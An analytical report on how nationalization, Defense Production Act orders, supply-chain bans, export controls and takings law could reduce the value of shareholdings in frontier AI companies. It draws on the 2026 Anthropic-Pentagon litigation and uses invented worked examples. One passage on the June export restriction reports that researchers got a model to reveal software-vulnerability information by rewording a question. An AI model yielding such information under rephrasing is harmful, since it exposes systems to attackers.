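# Nationalization and windfall taxation of frontier AI companies: how to judge the risk to shareholders

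## What a shareholder owns and how a state can take it

Shareholders in a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general AI models, have to judge how much of their shares' value might go to the state. A government could take over the company, order it to do public work, ask for a stake in it, or tax it more heavily than other firms. Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or a controlling part of it, is the most familiar of these possibilities but probably not the most likely. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks seizure is unlikely in most democracies. But Kalash counts equity stakes, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes as the start of nationalization, and by that definition it has already begun.

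That definition is too wide to be useful to a shareholder, because a large government contract can raise a share price as easily as lower it. Soft nationalization is a narrower term. It means that the state gains control of a company's decisions through contracts, orders, vetoes or small stakes, without owning the company. A shareholder still has to work out how each measure affects the share itself.

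### Three rights in one share

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's future profit, a vote on company matters, and the right to sell the share. The price mostly reflects the claim on profit. The vote matters because whoever controls a company influences how much profit it makes and decides what happens to the money. The right to sell lets the owner get cash without waiting for future profit, and get out before something bad happens.

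Companies can split these rights up, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has split them further than most. Its share classes are set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it lists on a stock exchange. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry a claim on profit and one vote each. Class N shares carry the same claim on profit but no vote. They go mainly to business partners and, according to the newsletter thezvi, also to the company's Public Benefit Fund. A single Class F share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profit. Another special class lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other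 three, which the founders can fill by themselves.

So an outside holder of Anthropic owns a full claim on profit and a vote that cannot decide anything. If the state took control of the company's decisions and left the shares alone, the founders and trustees would lose power and the outsider would lose none, having had none. The outsider's loss would come later, if officials ran the company for something other than profit. The founders at least share the outsider's interest in the price. They own about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price by the figures in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Officials would have no such stake. (Anthropic's holders never had a pure promise of profit, though. It is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must weigh the stockholders' money against the interests of other people and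 a stated public purpose.)

Even without state action, a shareholder may also lack the right to sell. Amazon, for example, must keep its Anthropic shares for six months to a year after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

### What each kind of state action removes

State measures fall into five kinds, which differ in the rights they touch.

| State action | Claim on profit | Vote | Right to sell | Example |
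| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure | Gone | Gone | Gone | In 2008 the British government took over the bank Northern Rock, shares included |
| Compelled service | Smaller, if the order pays less than other customers would | Intact, but managers cannot refuse the order | Intact | In 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on government orders, to make General Motors build ventilators |
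| Government stake | Smaller, unless the state pays full price | Smaller, or subject to a veto | Intact | The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel |
| Special tax | Smaller | Intact | Intact | In 2022 Britain put an extra 25 percent levy on North Sea oil and gas profits |
| Limits on sales | Smaller, if the limit covers the company's products | Intact | Narrower, if the limit covers the shares | In 2018 President Trump blocked Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, whose shareholders lost the chance to sell at the offered price |

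The kinds overlap in practice. Kalash mentions that Washington has experimented with letting sellers export strategic chips in return for a share of the revenue, which turns a limit on sales into something close to a tax. Government stakes vary even more. Kalash would have governments hold small non-voting stakes through a separate fund, which would take some profit from existing shareholders but no control. A golden share gives a government a veto over named company decisions, whatever its economic stake, and may take no profit directly.

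The number of rights a measure removes is also a poor guide to how much shareholders lose, so comparing measures requires a single number for the loss. Seizure removes all three rights, but a seizure that pays owners 90 percent of the value hurts them less than a permanent 30 percent tax on profit, which formally leaves every right in place.

### The retained fraction

The retained fraction is the part of a holding's value that the shareholder still has after the state has acted, compensation included:

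retained fraction = (value of the shares afterwards + compensation) ÷ (value of the shares had the state not acted)

A fraction of 1 means the holder lost nothing, and 0 means the holder lost everything.

The market price on the day before an announcement is the wrong denominator for that division, because it may already reflect the risk of state action. Suppose a share would be worth $100 with no state action, and investors see an even chance that the state will take half. The price falls to about $75 before the state acts. If the state then takes half, the share is worth $50, which is two thirds of the last market price but only half of what the holder would otherwise have had, so the retained fraction is 0.5. The choice of baseline also matters when a company gives something up to avoid worse treatment. Kalash suggests that giving up a small slice of equity may do AI companies less harm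 than punitive regulation, antitrust action or a forced break-up. If so, giving up the stake is a gain compared with what the company would otherwise have faced, even though it is a loss compared with no state action.

A fund that holds $10 million of shares in an invented company worth $1 trillion will serve as a running example. The company sells only AI, and the fund owns a hundred-thousandth of it. Some made-up cases show how the fraction behaves:

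- The company issues new shares to the government, which pays nothing and ends up with 5 percent. Existing holders suffer dilution, a fall in their percentage of the company, and the fund's shares are worth $9.5 million. The retained fraction is 0.95.
- The government buys the same 5 percent at the market price. It pays about $53 billion into the company, which is now worth about $1.053 trillion. The fund has a smaller slice of a larger total, still worth $10 million, and the fraction is 1.
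- A permanent tax takes a fifth of every future year's profit. If nothing else changes, the fraction is about 0.8.
- The state seizes the company and pays the full $10 million, but five years later and without interest. For a fund that could have earned 8 percent a year elsewhere, that payment is worth $6.8 million on the day of the seizure, a fraction of 0.68.

The fraction measures the holder's loss, which may be larger than the state's gain. If an order diverts a company's best engineers from work worth $50 billion to a project that officials value at $5 billion, most of the difference is lost to everyone. The fund needs a separate retained fraction for each route a government might take, and each later section gives the fraction for one route.

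### Who owns the leading companies

Until November 2026, ordinary investors could not buy shares in a large company that only built AI models. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering comprised 1.127 billion Class A shares, between 8 and 9 percent of all its shares, at $83 each. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares. Working from the final prospectus, Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, or slightly less once the underwriters' extra shares are counted. Amazon's exposure is larger than its stake because it also holds notes that could convert into more shares.

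Press reports give two values for Anthropic, about $1.3 trillion and about $1.8 trillion, both based on the first day's closing price of $97.17. (The price fell to $88.91 a day later.) The Paypers explains that the lower figure counts only existing shares, while the higher one adds shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' options. A buyer who uses the lower figure overstates their stake in the company by more than a third. The same ambiguity affects government stakes, because 5 percent of the existing shares is a good deal less than 5 percent of the fuller count.

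OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still unlisted. It raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and has put off its listing. Outsiders mostly invest through funds. The asset managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price took part in the November round, and OpenAI is working with banks to reach wealthy individuals and retail investors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its whole board. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24 percent by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), and the Foundation's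 has presumably changed too. Someone who owns OpenAI shares directly has no exchange on which to sell them, so the third right is weak there even without government action.

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of his rocket and satellite company SpaceX in a February merger, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026), and SpaceX listed in June. Musk has more than half of the votes, as International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* (2026) notes. A merger with his car company Tesla would combine the AI business with even more non-AI business, but UNN's *Musk could create a $3.5 trillion company* reports that the two sides have reached no agreement. Google and Meta build their models in units of larger groups, and investors cannot buy shares in those units alone, only in Meta or in Google's parent, Alphabet.

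### Why a shareholder in Google is less exposed

Alphabet took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $82.0 billion from advertising and $30.7 billion from cloud computing (ABC Color, *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses*, 2026). If the state took Google's model-building unit without payment, and the unit made up a fifth of Alphabet's value, the retained fraction would be 0.8. The one-fifth share is a guess, since Alphabet does not publish the figure. The retained fraction would be 0 if the state did the same to the invented company that sells only AI.

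The true figure for Alphabet would be lower than 0.8, because its other businesses use the unit's models. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI investment with driving growth in search queries. Alphabet's shareholders also own part of Anthropic through Google's stake, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts at 3.6 to 4 percent of Alphabet's market value. A $10 million holding in Alphabet therefore includes at most $400,000 of Anthropic.

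Microsoft's holders are more exposed to a company that Microsoft does not control. Its 24 percent of OpenAI is worth about $300 billion at the November valuation, about 8 percent of the $3.8 trillion market value that Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives for Microsoft. OpenAI's payments also made up nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter, so a government order that cut OpenAI's spending would reduce both Microsoft's revenue and the value of its stake. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports that AI brought in $7.6 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue last quarter, mostly from renting out computing capacity to developers such as Anthropic and Google. SpaceX's holders stand to lose more if a state puts financial pressure on those customers than if it takes Grok.

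### Why charities and long-term funds hold these shares

Charities own some of the largest holdings. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Smaller charities and long-term funds buy shares in AI companies because they expect them to be worth most if AI transforms the economy. Wages may then matter less and ownership of AI companies more, and a charity that works on the consequences of AI, or helps people who lose their jobs to it, would need far more money than it does today.

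Governments would have the strongest reason to act if AI transforms the economy, which is also when the shares would be worth most. Suppose a fund's $10 million holding becomes $100 million if AI transforms the economy and stays at $10 million if it does not, with even odds. If the state takes half of the holding in the first case and nothing in the second, the fund keeps an average of 75 percent across the two cases. But its expected holding falls from $55 million to $30 million, so it keeps only about 55 percent of the expected value.

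## Whether the US government could seize or direct an AI company under existing law

No current US law lets a president take ownership of an AI company by order alone. Several laws let the president direct part of what such a company does or stop others from dealing with it, and in 2026 the Trump administration used the latter kind against Anthropic. When the government acts against a company, anyone can check which statute officials rely on, what it allows, what its limits are, and who can challenge the action in court.

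### The steel mills case

In April 1952, during the Korean War and with a steel strike about to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, not on any statute. Shareholders kept their shares, and the company presidents kept their jobs but answered to the government. The companies sued at once. On June 2, less than eight weeks after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman returned the mills, and the strike went ahead.

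Later judges have leaned more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by where Congress stands on them:

- If Congress has approved the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest and a court will rarely stop him.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a zone of twilight, and the result depends on the circumstances.
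- If the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its weakest. He wins only if the Constitution gives the power to him and keeps it from Congress.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had already passed laws on seizing plants and Truman had followed none of them.

A president who seized an AI company today would probably fall into the same category. The Defense Production Act (DPA) originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Government lawyers could reply that letting a power lapse is not the same as forbidding it, which would move the case into the zone of twilight. But Truman lost even though the country was at war and the army needed the steel for weapons.

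Two older laws come closer to seizure. One is part of the Selective Service Act of 1948, and the other is in the military's procurement code and applies in war or when war is imminent. Both let the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a military order, and both require fair compensation for the owner. Congress wrote them for factories and mines, and it is unclear whether they would cover a data centre or a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work). Even if they did, the government would run the facility temporarily, and shareholders would keep their shares.

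### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress has kept three titles of the Defense Production Act in force. Title I lets the president direct production, Title III lets him pay for more of it, and Title VII covers information-gathering, among other things. President Biden used Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Title I matters much more to shareholders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the two powers that Title I grants.

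The first power is the priority order, a government contract marked as a priority, which the company must fill before other customers' orders. An AI company would have to serve the Pentagon's requests first, using the same model that other customers use. The government still pays, and the regulations stop a company from charging it more than comparable customers. Officials use this power routinely, including for software, and it costs shareholders very little.

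The second power is broader and much less used. Besides requiring a company to accept a contract, the president can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence needs. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian buyers during the Korean War, and two administrations used it to redirect vaccines and test kits during the pandemic. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, has shown that it has hardly been used otherwise. Computing capacity is the scarce resource in an AI company, so an allocation order might reserve a share of the data centres for defence work and leave the rest for other customers.

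The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make a company supply something it does not sell. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state this clearly, and did not. The regulations partly support him, since a company may refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts may also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges want clear words from Congress before they accept an official's claim to a vast power.

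Much therefore depends on what counts as a new product. Rozenshtein considers two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic. In the first, it asks for Claude as it is, without the contract terms that rule out certain uses. Government lawyers would argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic's lawyers that it is a product the company doesn't sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a somewhat stronger case. In the second, the Pentagon orders Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself, which looks much more like a demand for a new product. A loose precedent is a 2016 case in which a New York magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, although the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the DPA. A retraining order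 would also raise the question of whether training a model is a form of speech protected by the First Amendment.

This is mostly reassuring for shareholders. The order that would cost them most, one taking the best researchers off the company's own work to build something for the state, has the weakest legal basis. An order to hand over an existing model on the government's terms is more likely to hold up in court, but would cost them less.

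The DPA also lets rival companies coordinate under voluntary, government-approved agreements that give them a defence against antitrust suits. The section that allows these agreements is one of the few that never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). It would be a natural starting point for a national AI project.

Most of the rest of the Defense Production Act was set to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration was using the law again in late October, this time to raise fuel production, so Congress has presumably extended it temporarily. Shareholders should check the current expiration date because agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though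 existing ones stay in force, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

A company that defies a DPA order commits a crime, so the usual advice is to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days.

### Emergency powers, export controls and contract bans

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is less of a threat to most shareholders than it sounds. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. For example, he could freeze a foreign investor's shares in an AI company, or forbid the company to serve customers in a named country. He could not use the law to take over a wholly American-owned business, and he could confiscate foreign property only during armed conflict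 or after an attack on the United States. Courts have enforced the law's limits. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's IEEPA orders against the video app TikTok, partly because the law exempts informational materials. An AI company might make the same argument. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the main tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA.

Export controls reach further into an AI company's business. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled software or technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Congress also exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company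 can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it can't use its easiest argument, that the order is arbitrary.

The government can also refuse to buy. No company has a right to federal contracts, and ordinary procurement law lets an agency pick another supplier. Two other statutes, both of which the Pentagon used against Anthropic, let officials exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger that someone will tamper with what the government buys. Section 3252 of the military code covers sensitive Pentagon systems, and a company can challenge its use in a federal trial court. Challenges under section 4713 of the federal contracting code, enacted in 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit appeals court.

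### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

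On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He said the Pentagon might instead use the DPA to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. The government did not invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA). A few days earlier, Rozenshtein had pointed out that Hegseth's threats to use the DPA and to apply the supply-chain label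 contradicted each other, since a company can hardly be both indispensable to the military and a danger to it. He also thought the DPA threat could work without an order, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures on March 26, a month after they began, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no notice or chance to respond. She also found that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, which does not describe a supplier who argues openly about contract terms. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic. Lin made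 her injunction permanent and refused to pause it even briefly, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

Anthropic's one significant defeat in California was on its claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop the company's products. Lin held that Anthropic had mentioned some contracting statutes only in passing, and that under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, exceeding a statute is not by itself a breach of the Constitution. The ruling was narrow and the point thinly argued, but it suggests that *Youngstown* protects an owner from seizure much better than it protects a supplier from losing the government's business. Lin also made clear that the Pentagon could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

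The second suit concerns a separate label under section 4713, which Lin's rulings do not affect, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the label, weighing what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a panel upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that a supplier's conduct is what matters under the statute, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some tasks, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.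 The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may still buy it.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the government's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He says a company is free to criticise the government or turn down its business, but the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Although that is a good reason to change supplier, it does not justify ordering every defence contractor to shun the company, which was the government action that could have done the most damage.

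Neither case is clearly over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. In the D.C. case, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the panel's decision, and that the administration opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

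### The June export restriction

On June 12, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for everyone after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. The company probably did this because the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States and working for American customers, and an online service cannot quickly check every user's nationality.

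According to press accounts collected in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, triggered the restriction. Its researchers had found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rewording a question, and Amazon took this to the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models would reveal the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue its case, and the government later withdrew the restriction.

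This time, one department's order removed the company's best products from the market without an ultimatum or a court ruling. Outside experts disputed the concern behind the order. Export controls are also likely to hit the newest and most capable models first, and a share price based on expected growth depends on those models.

### What the two episodes cost shareholders

Nobody took a share from Anthropic's holders in either episode. What they lost was revenue, and some of their confidence about future revenue.

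Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from the Pentagon and defence contractors, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask whether they could safely keep dealing with it, and investors raised similar worries. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic submitted these figures as evidence to win an injunction, but the government offered no evidence against them.

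The ban on dealings could have done far more damage. Amazon and Google both sell cloud computing to the military and supply the computing capacity Anthropic uses to train and run its models. If they had read Hegseth's words literally and obeyed, Anthropic would have had trouble operating at all. The ban lasted a month.

The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose after the measures. Lin answered that it rose because her injunction had restored the earlier position. The valuation kept rising after June, from nearly $1 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, by the lower of the two counts, on the first day of trading in November. This doesn't prove that shareholders lost nothing, since nobody can observe what the shares would have been worth without the two episodes, but it does suggest that investors saw both as temporary. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg quotes,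 expected the June dispute to end within days and start up again about six weeks later. If he is right, shareholders would face a series of small losses.

Shareholders also get nothing back when the company wins. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an unlawful decision but not award damages, so the company cannot recover the revenue it lost between February and March. Shareholders usually cannot sue over the loss either, because the law treats the injury as the company's. Several investors and foundations, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network, took part in the D.C. case, but only as friends of the court supporting Anthropic.

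Some of the loss was Anthropic's choice, because its managers could have accepted the Pentagon's terms, as competitors reportedly did, and kept the revenue. They refused because they thought the two uses were wrong or unsafe, and a public benefit corporation may refuse business on those grounds. A fund that holds shares in several AI companies will therefore lose more from the same government threat in some than in others, depending on what each company's managers are prepared to refuse.

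### Whether a determined government can change the law

All these limits apply to the president acting alone, or to Congress as it has legislated so far. They might be worth little against a government that badly wanted an AI company, because Congress could pass a new law allowing the seizure. After coal strikes in the spring of 1943, Congress passed a law within two months, over Roosevelt's veto, that gave the president power to seize struck plants. A similar statute today would put a seizure in Jackson's first category, where *Youngstown* would not help the owners.

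The history of the Defense Production Act (DPA) suggests that Congress would be slow to pass a law to take over an AI company. Most people in Washington regard the DPA as essential, yet Congress let it lapse for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A law to take over one of the world's most valuable companies would be far more controversial. It would need the approval of both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Passing it would take at least weeks, in public, while the shares were still trading.

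A new statute could not remove the Constitution's protections. If it took property, the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation, which might not match what the owners think they have lost.

Congress is more likely to make a smaller change to the law than to pass a proposal for nationalization. The DPA expires often, and any bill to renew it could add a new power over AI with little debate. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes one pending bill that would extend the law for five years and change several of its provisions. If a renewal bill made clear that the president can order a company to develop a product it does not sell, it would resolve the disagreement between Baker and the agencies against the companies. Shareholders who want early warning should read the renewal bills, even though nationalization proposals will get more press.

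The government may also not need a new law after losing a case, because officials can choose from two contracting laws, an export law and the DPA. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that a week after Lin's August ruling, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic announced that the company was still a supply-chain risk. The label under the other statute still stood, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it three weeks later.

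### The retained fraction under existing law

The invented $1 trillion company can be used to put rough numbers on each kind of order. Suppose it has annual revenue of $60 billion and profit of $30 billion, and that 5 percent of its value comes from defence customers and 40 percent from customers abroad. These figures are all made up, and shareholders can replace them with a real company's.

| What the government does | What the company loses | Retained fraction |
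| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority orders at the usual price | Almost nothing | About 1 |
| Takes a tenth of capacity at cost for two years | $6 billion of profit | 0.99 |
| Stops all sales for a month | $5 billion of revenue | 0.995 |
| Shuts the company out of defence work for good | Half to all of its defence business | 0.95 to 0.975 |
| Bars foreign customers for good | All business abroad | 0.6 |
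| Makes every defence contractor shun the company for good | Suppliers as well as customers | Perhaps 0.5, perhaps far less |

The orders in the first four rows would cost the fund with $10 million of shares at most $500,000. The table excludes customers who leave because they no longer trust the supply, so the true losses would be somewhat larger.

The last two rows differ in how well the law protects shareholders. No statute supported the contractor ban, and a judge stopped it in a month. A lasting ban on foreign customers would have a statutory basis, and courts would have little power to review it. The June episode showed how quickly the government can impose one. I would use 0.95 for this route in the ordinary case and 0.6 in the bad case, which is an export ban that the government does not withdraw.

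## What owners are paid when a government takes a company

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The clause turns a seizure into a forced sale rather than preventing it, and a court decides whether the government has taken anything and what a fair price would be. Owners have the strongest claim when officials openly take a sound business. They can claim much less when officials damage a business without taking possession of it, or when the government rescued the company first.

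### When the government has to pay

The simplest case is an outright taking, in which the government acquires all or part of the property itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, a 1982 case about a law that made a New York landlord give up a small part of her roof for a cable box. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, although landlords were normally paid only $1, once, under New York's rules. By the same reasoning, if a law took a tenth of a company's shares, the government would owe their owners compensation, unless courts accepted that the law was a tax.

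A government can also take a business temporarily. On May 1, 1943, to avert a national coal strike, President Roosevelt ordered his interior secretary to take possession of most of the country's coal mines. Mine officials had to act as the government's agents. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October 12, and the company sued for its operating losses of $36,128.96. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking, but the company collected only $2,241.26, the part of the loss that a lower court had traced mainly to a wage increase the government ordered. Four justices thought that whoever runs a business should keep its profits and bear its losses. A fifth would have held the government liable only for losses it caused, and the other four would have awarded nothing. Pewee had not appealed for the rest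 of the money, so the Court did not decide whether the company was entitled to it.

The usual measure for a temporary taking is the rental value of the property, so a profitable company would have more to claim than Pewee had. The invented $1 trillion company earns $30 billion a year. If the state ran it for six months, the rent would presumably be around $15 billion. Rivals could also overtake the company while its researchers spent half a year on government work, and that loss is harder to value. The Supreme Court allowed for something similar in *Kimball Laundry* (1949), when it held that the owners of an Omaha laundry could claim for customers they had lost while the Army ran it for more than three years.

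Owners may get nothing if officials restrict a business without taking possession. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, partly in the hope that miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until June 1945. Six companies won a ruling that the government owed them compensation, and the government estimated it could owe $30 million to $60 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because officials had never occupied or used the mines and the owners' losses were incidental to a lawful wartime regulation. An order that stopped an AI company's commercial training runs, to free chips and engineers for defence work, would closely resemble the gold order.

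A regulation can still go far enough to count as a taking. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that courts ask two questions. If the rule eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, it is a taking, though some judges would apply this only to land. If some value remains, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a case in which New York's landmark law stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building a tower on top of it:

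- how much the rule reduces the property's value;
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested;
- the character of the government's action, which means roughly how much it resembles an ordinary seizure.

The terminal's owners lost, and the Court cited older decisions upholding rules that had cut property values by 75 percent and 87.5 percent. A permanent ban on selling to foreign customers would reduce the hypothetical company's value by 40 percent. Its shareholders would probably receive no payment for that loss, particularly because the US government has restricted exports of sensitive technology for decades and investors know it.

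### How courts set the price

In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court described just compensation as the full value of the property in money, enough to leave the owner as well off as if the government had not taken it. Courts generally measure this by fair market value on the date of the taking, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. The Court admitted that where there are few recent sales, this test comes down to "a guess by informed persons". For a listed company, a judge would start from the share price. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so the parties would argue from funding rounds and financial models.

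The date matters a great deal for shares whose price rests on a small chance of enormous profits. A fund that owns AI shares because they might one day be worth ten times as much is paid what the market thinks that chance is worth, and gets nothing more if the profits arrive after the seizure. Officials may also know more than the market does. Suppose the invented company has built a model that will raise its value to $1.5 trillion, and officials who have tested the model take the company before anyone announces the model. Compensation at the market price would be two thirds of what the shares were about to be worth. The owners could offer evidence about the model, but they would have to convince a judge that buyers would have believed it.

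Payment also takes time. When the federal government takes land, it can deposit its own estimate of the price with the court and get title at once. The court sets the final price later and adds interest on any shortfall. If the estimate was too high, the owner must pay back the difference, as three of the landowners in *Miller* had to. A law to take an AI company would need its own procedure, but courts normally treat interest as part of just compensation when payment comes after the taking. The five-year wait without interest in the first section's example is therefore unlikely. An owner who agrees a price by contract, however, may not be able to recover interest on a late payment, according to Justia's *Just Compensation*.

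The payment also depends on what the government takes. If it takes the shares or the whole business, the price covers the business, but if it permanently takes only land and buildings, courts have traditionally not made it pay for the business lost with them. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Army had taken a Maryland family's land for a weapons proving ground, which ended their business of growing and canning a special grade of corn. The Supreme Court allowed them nothing for the business. A government that took only an AI company's data centres could argue that it owed only the price of the buildings and chips, even if the company had no other way to serve its customers.

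### Value that the government's own need created

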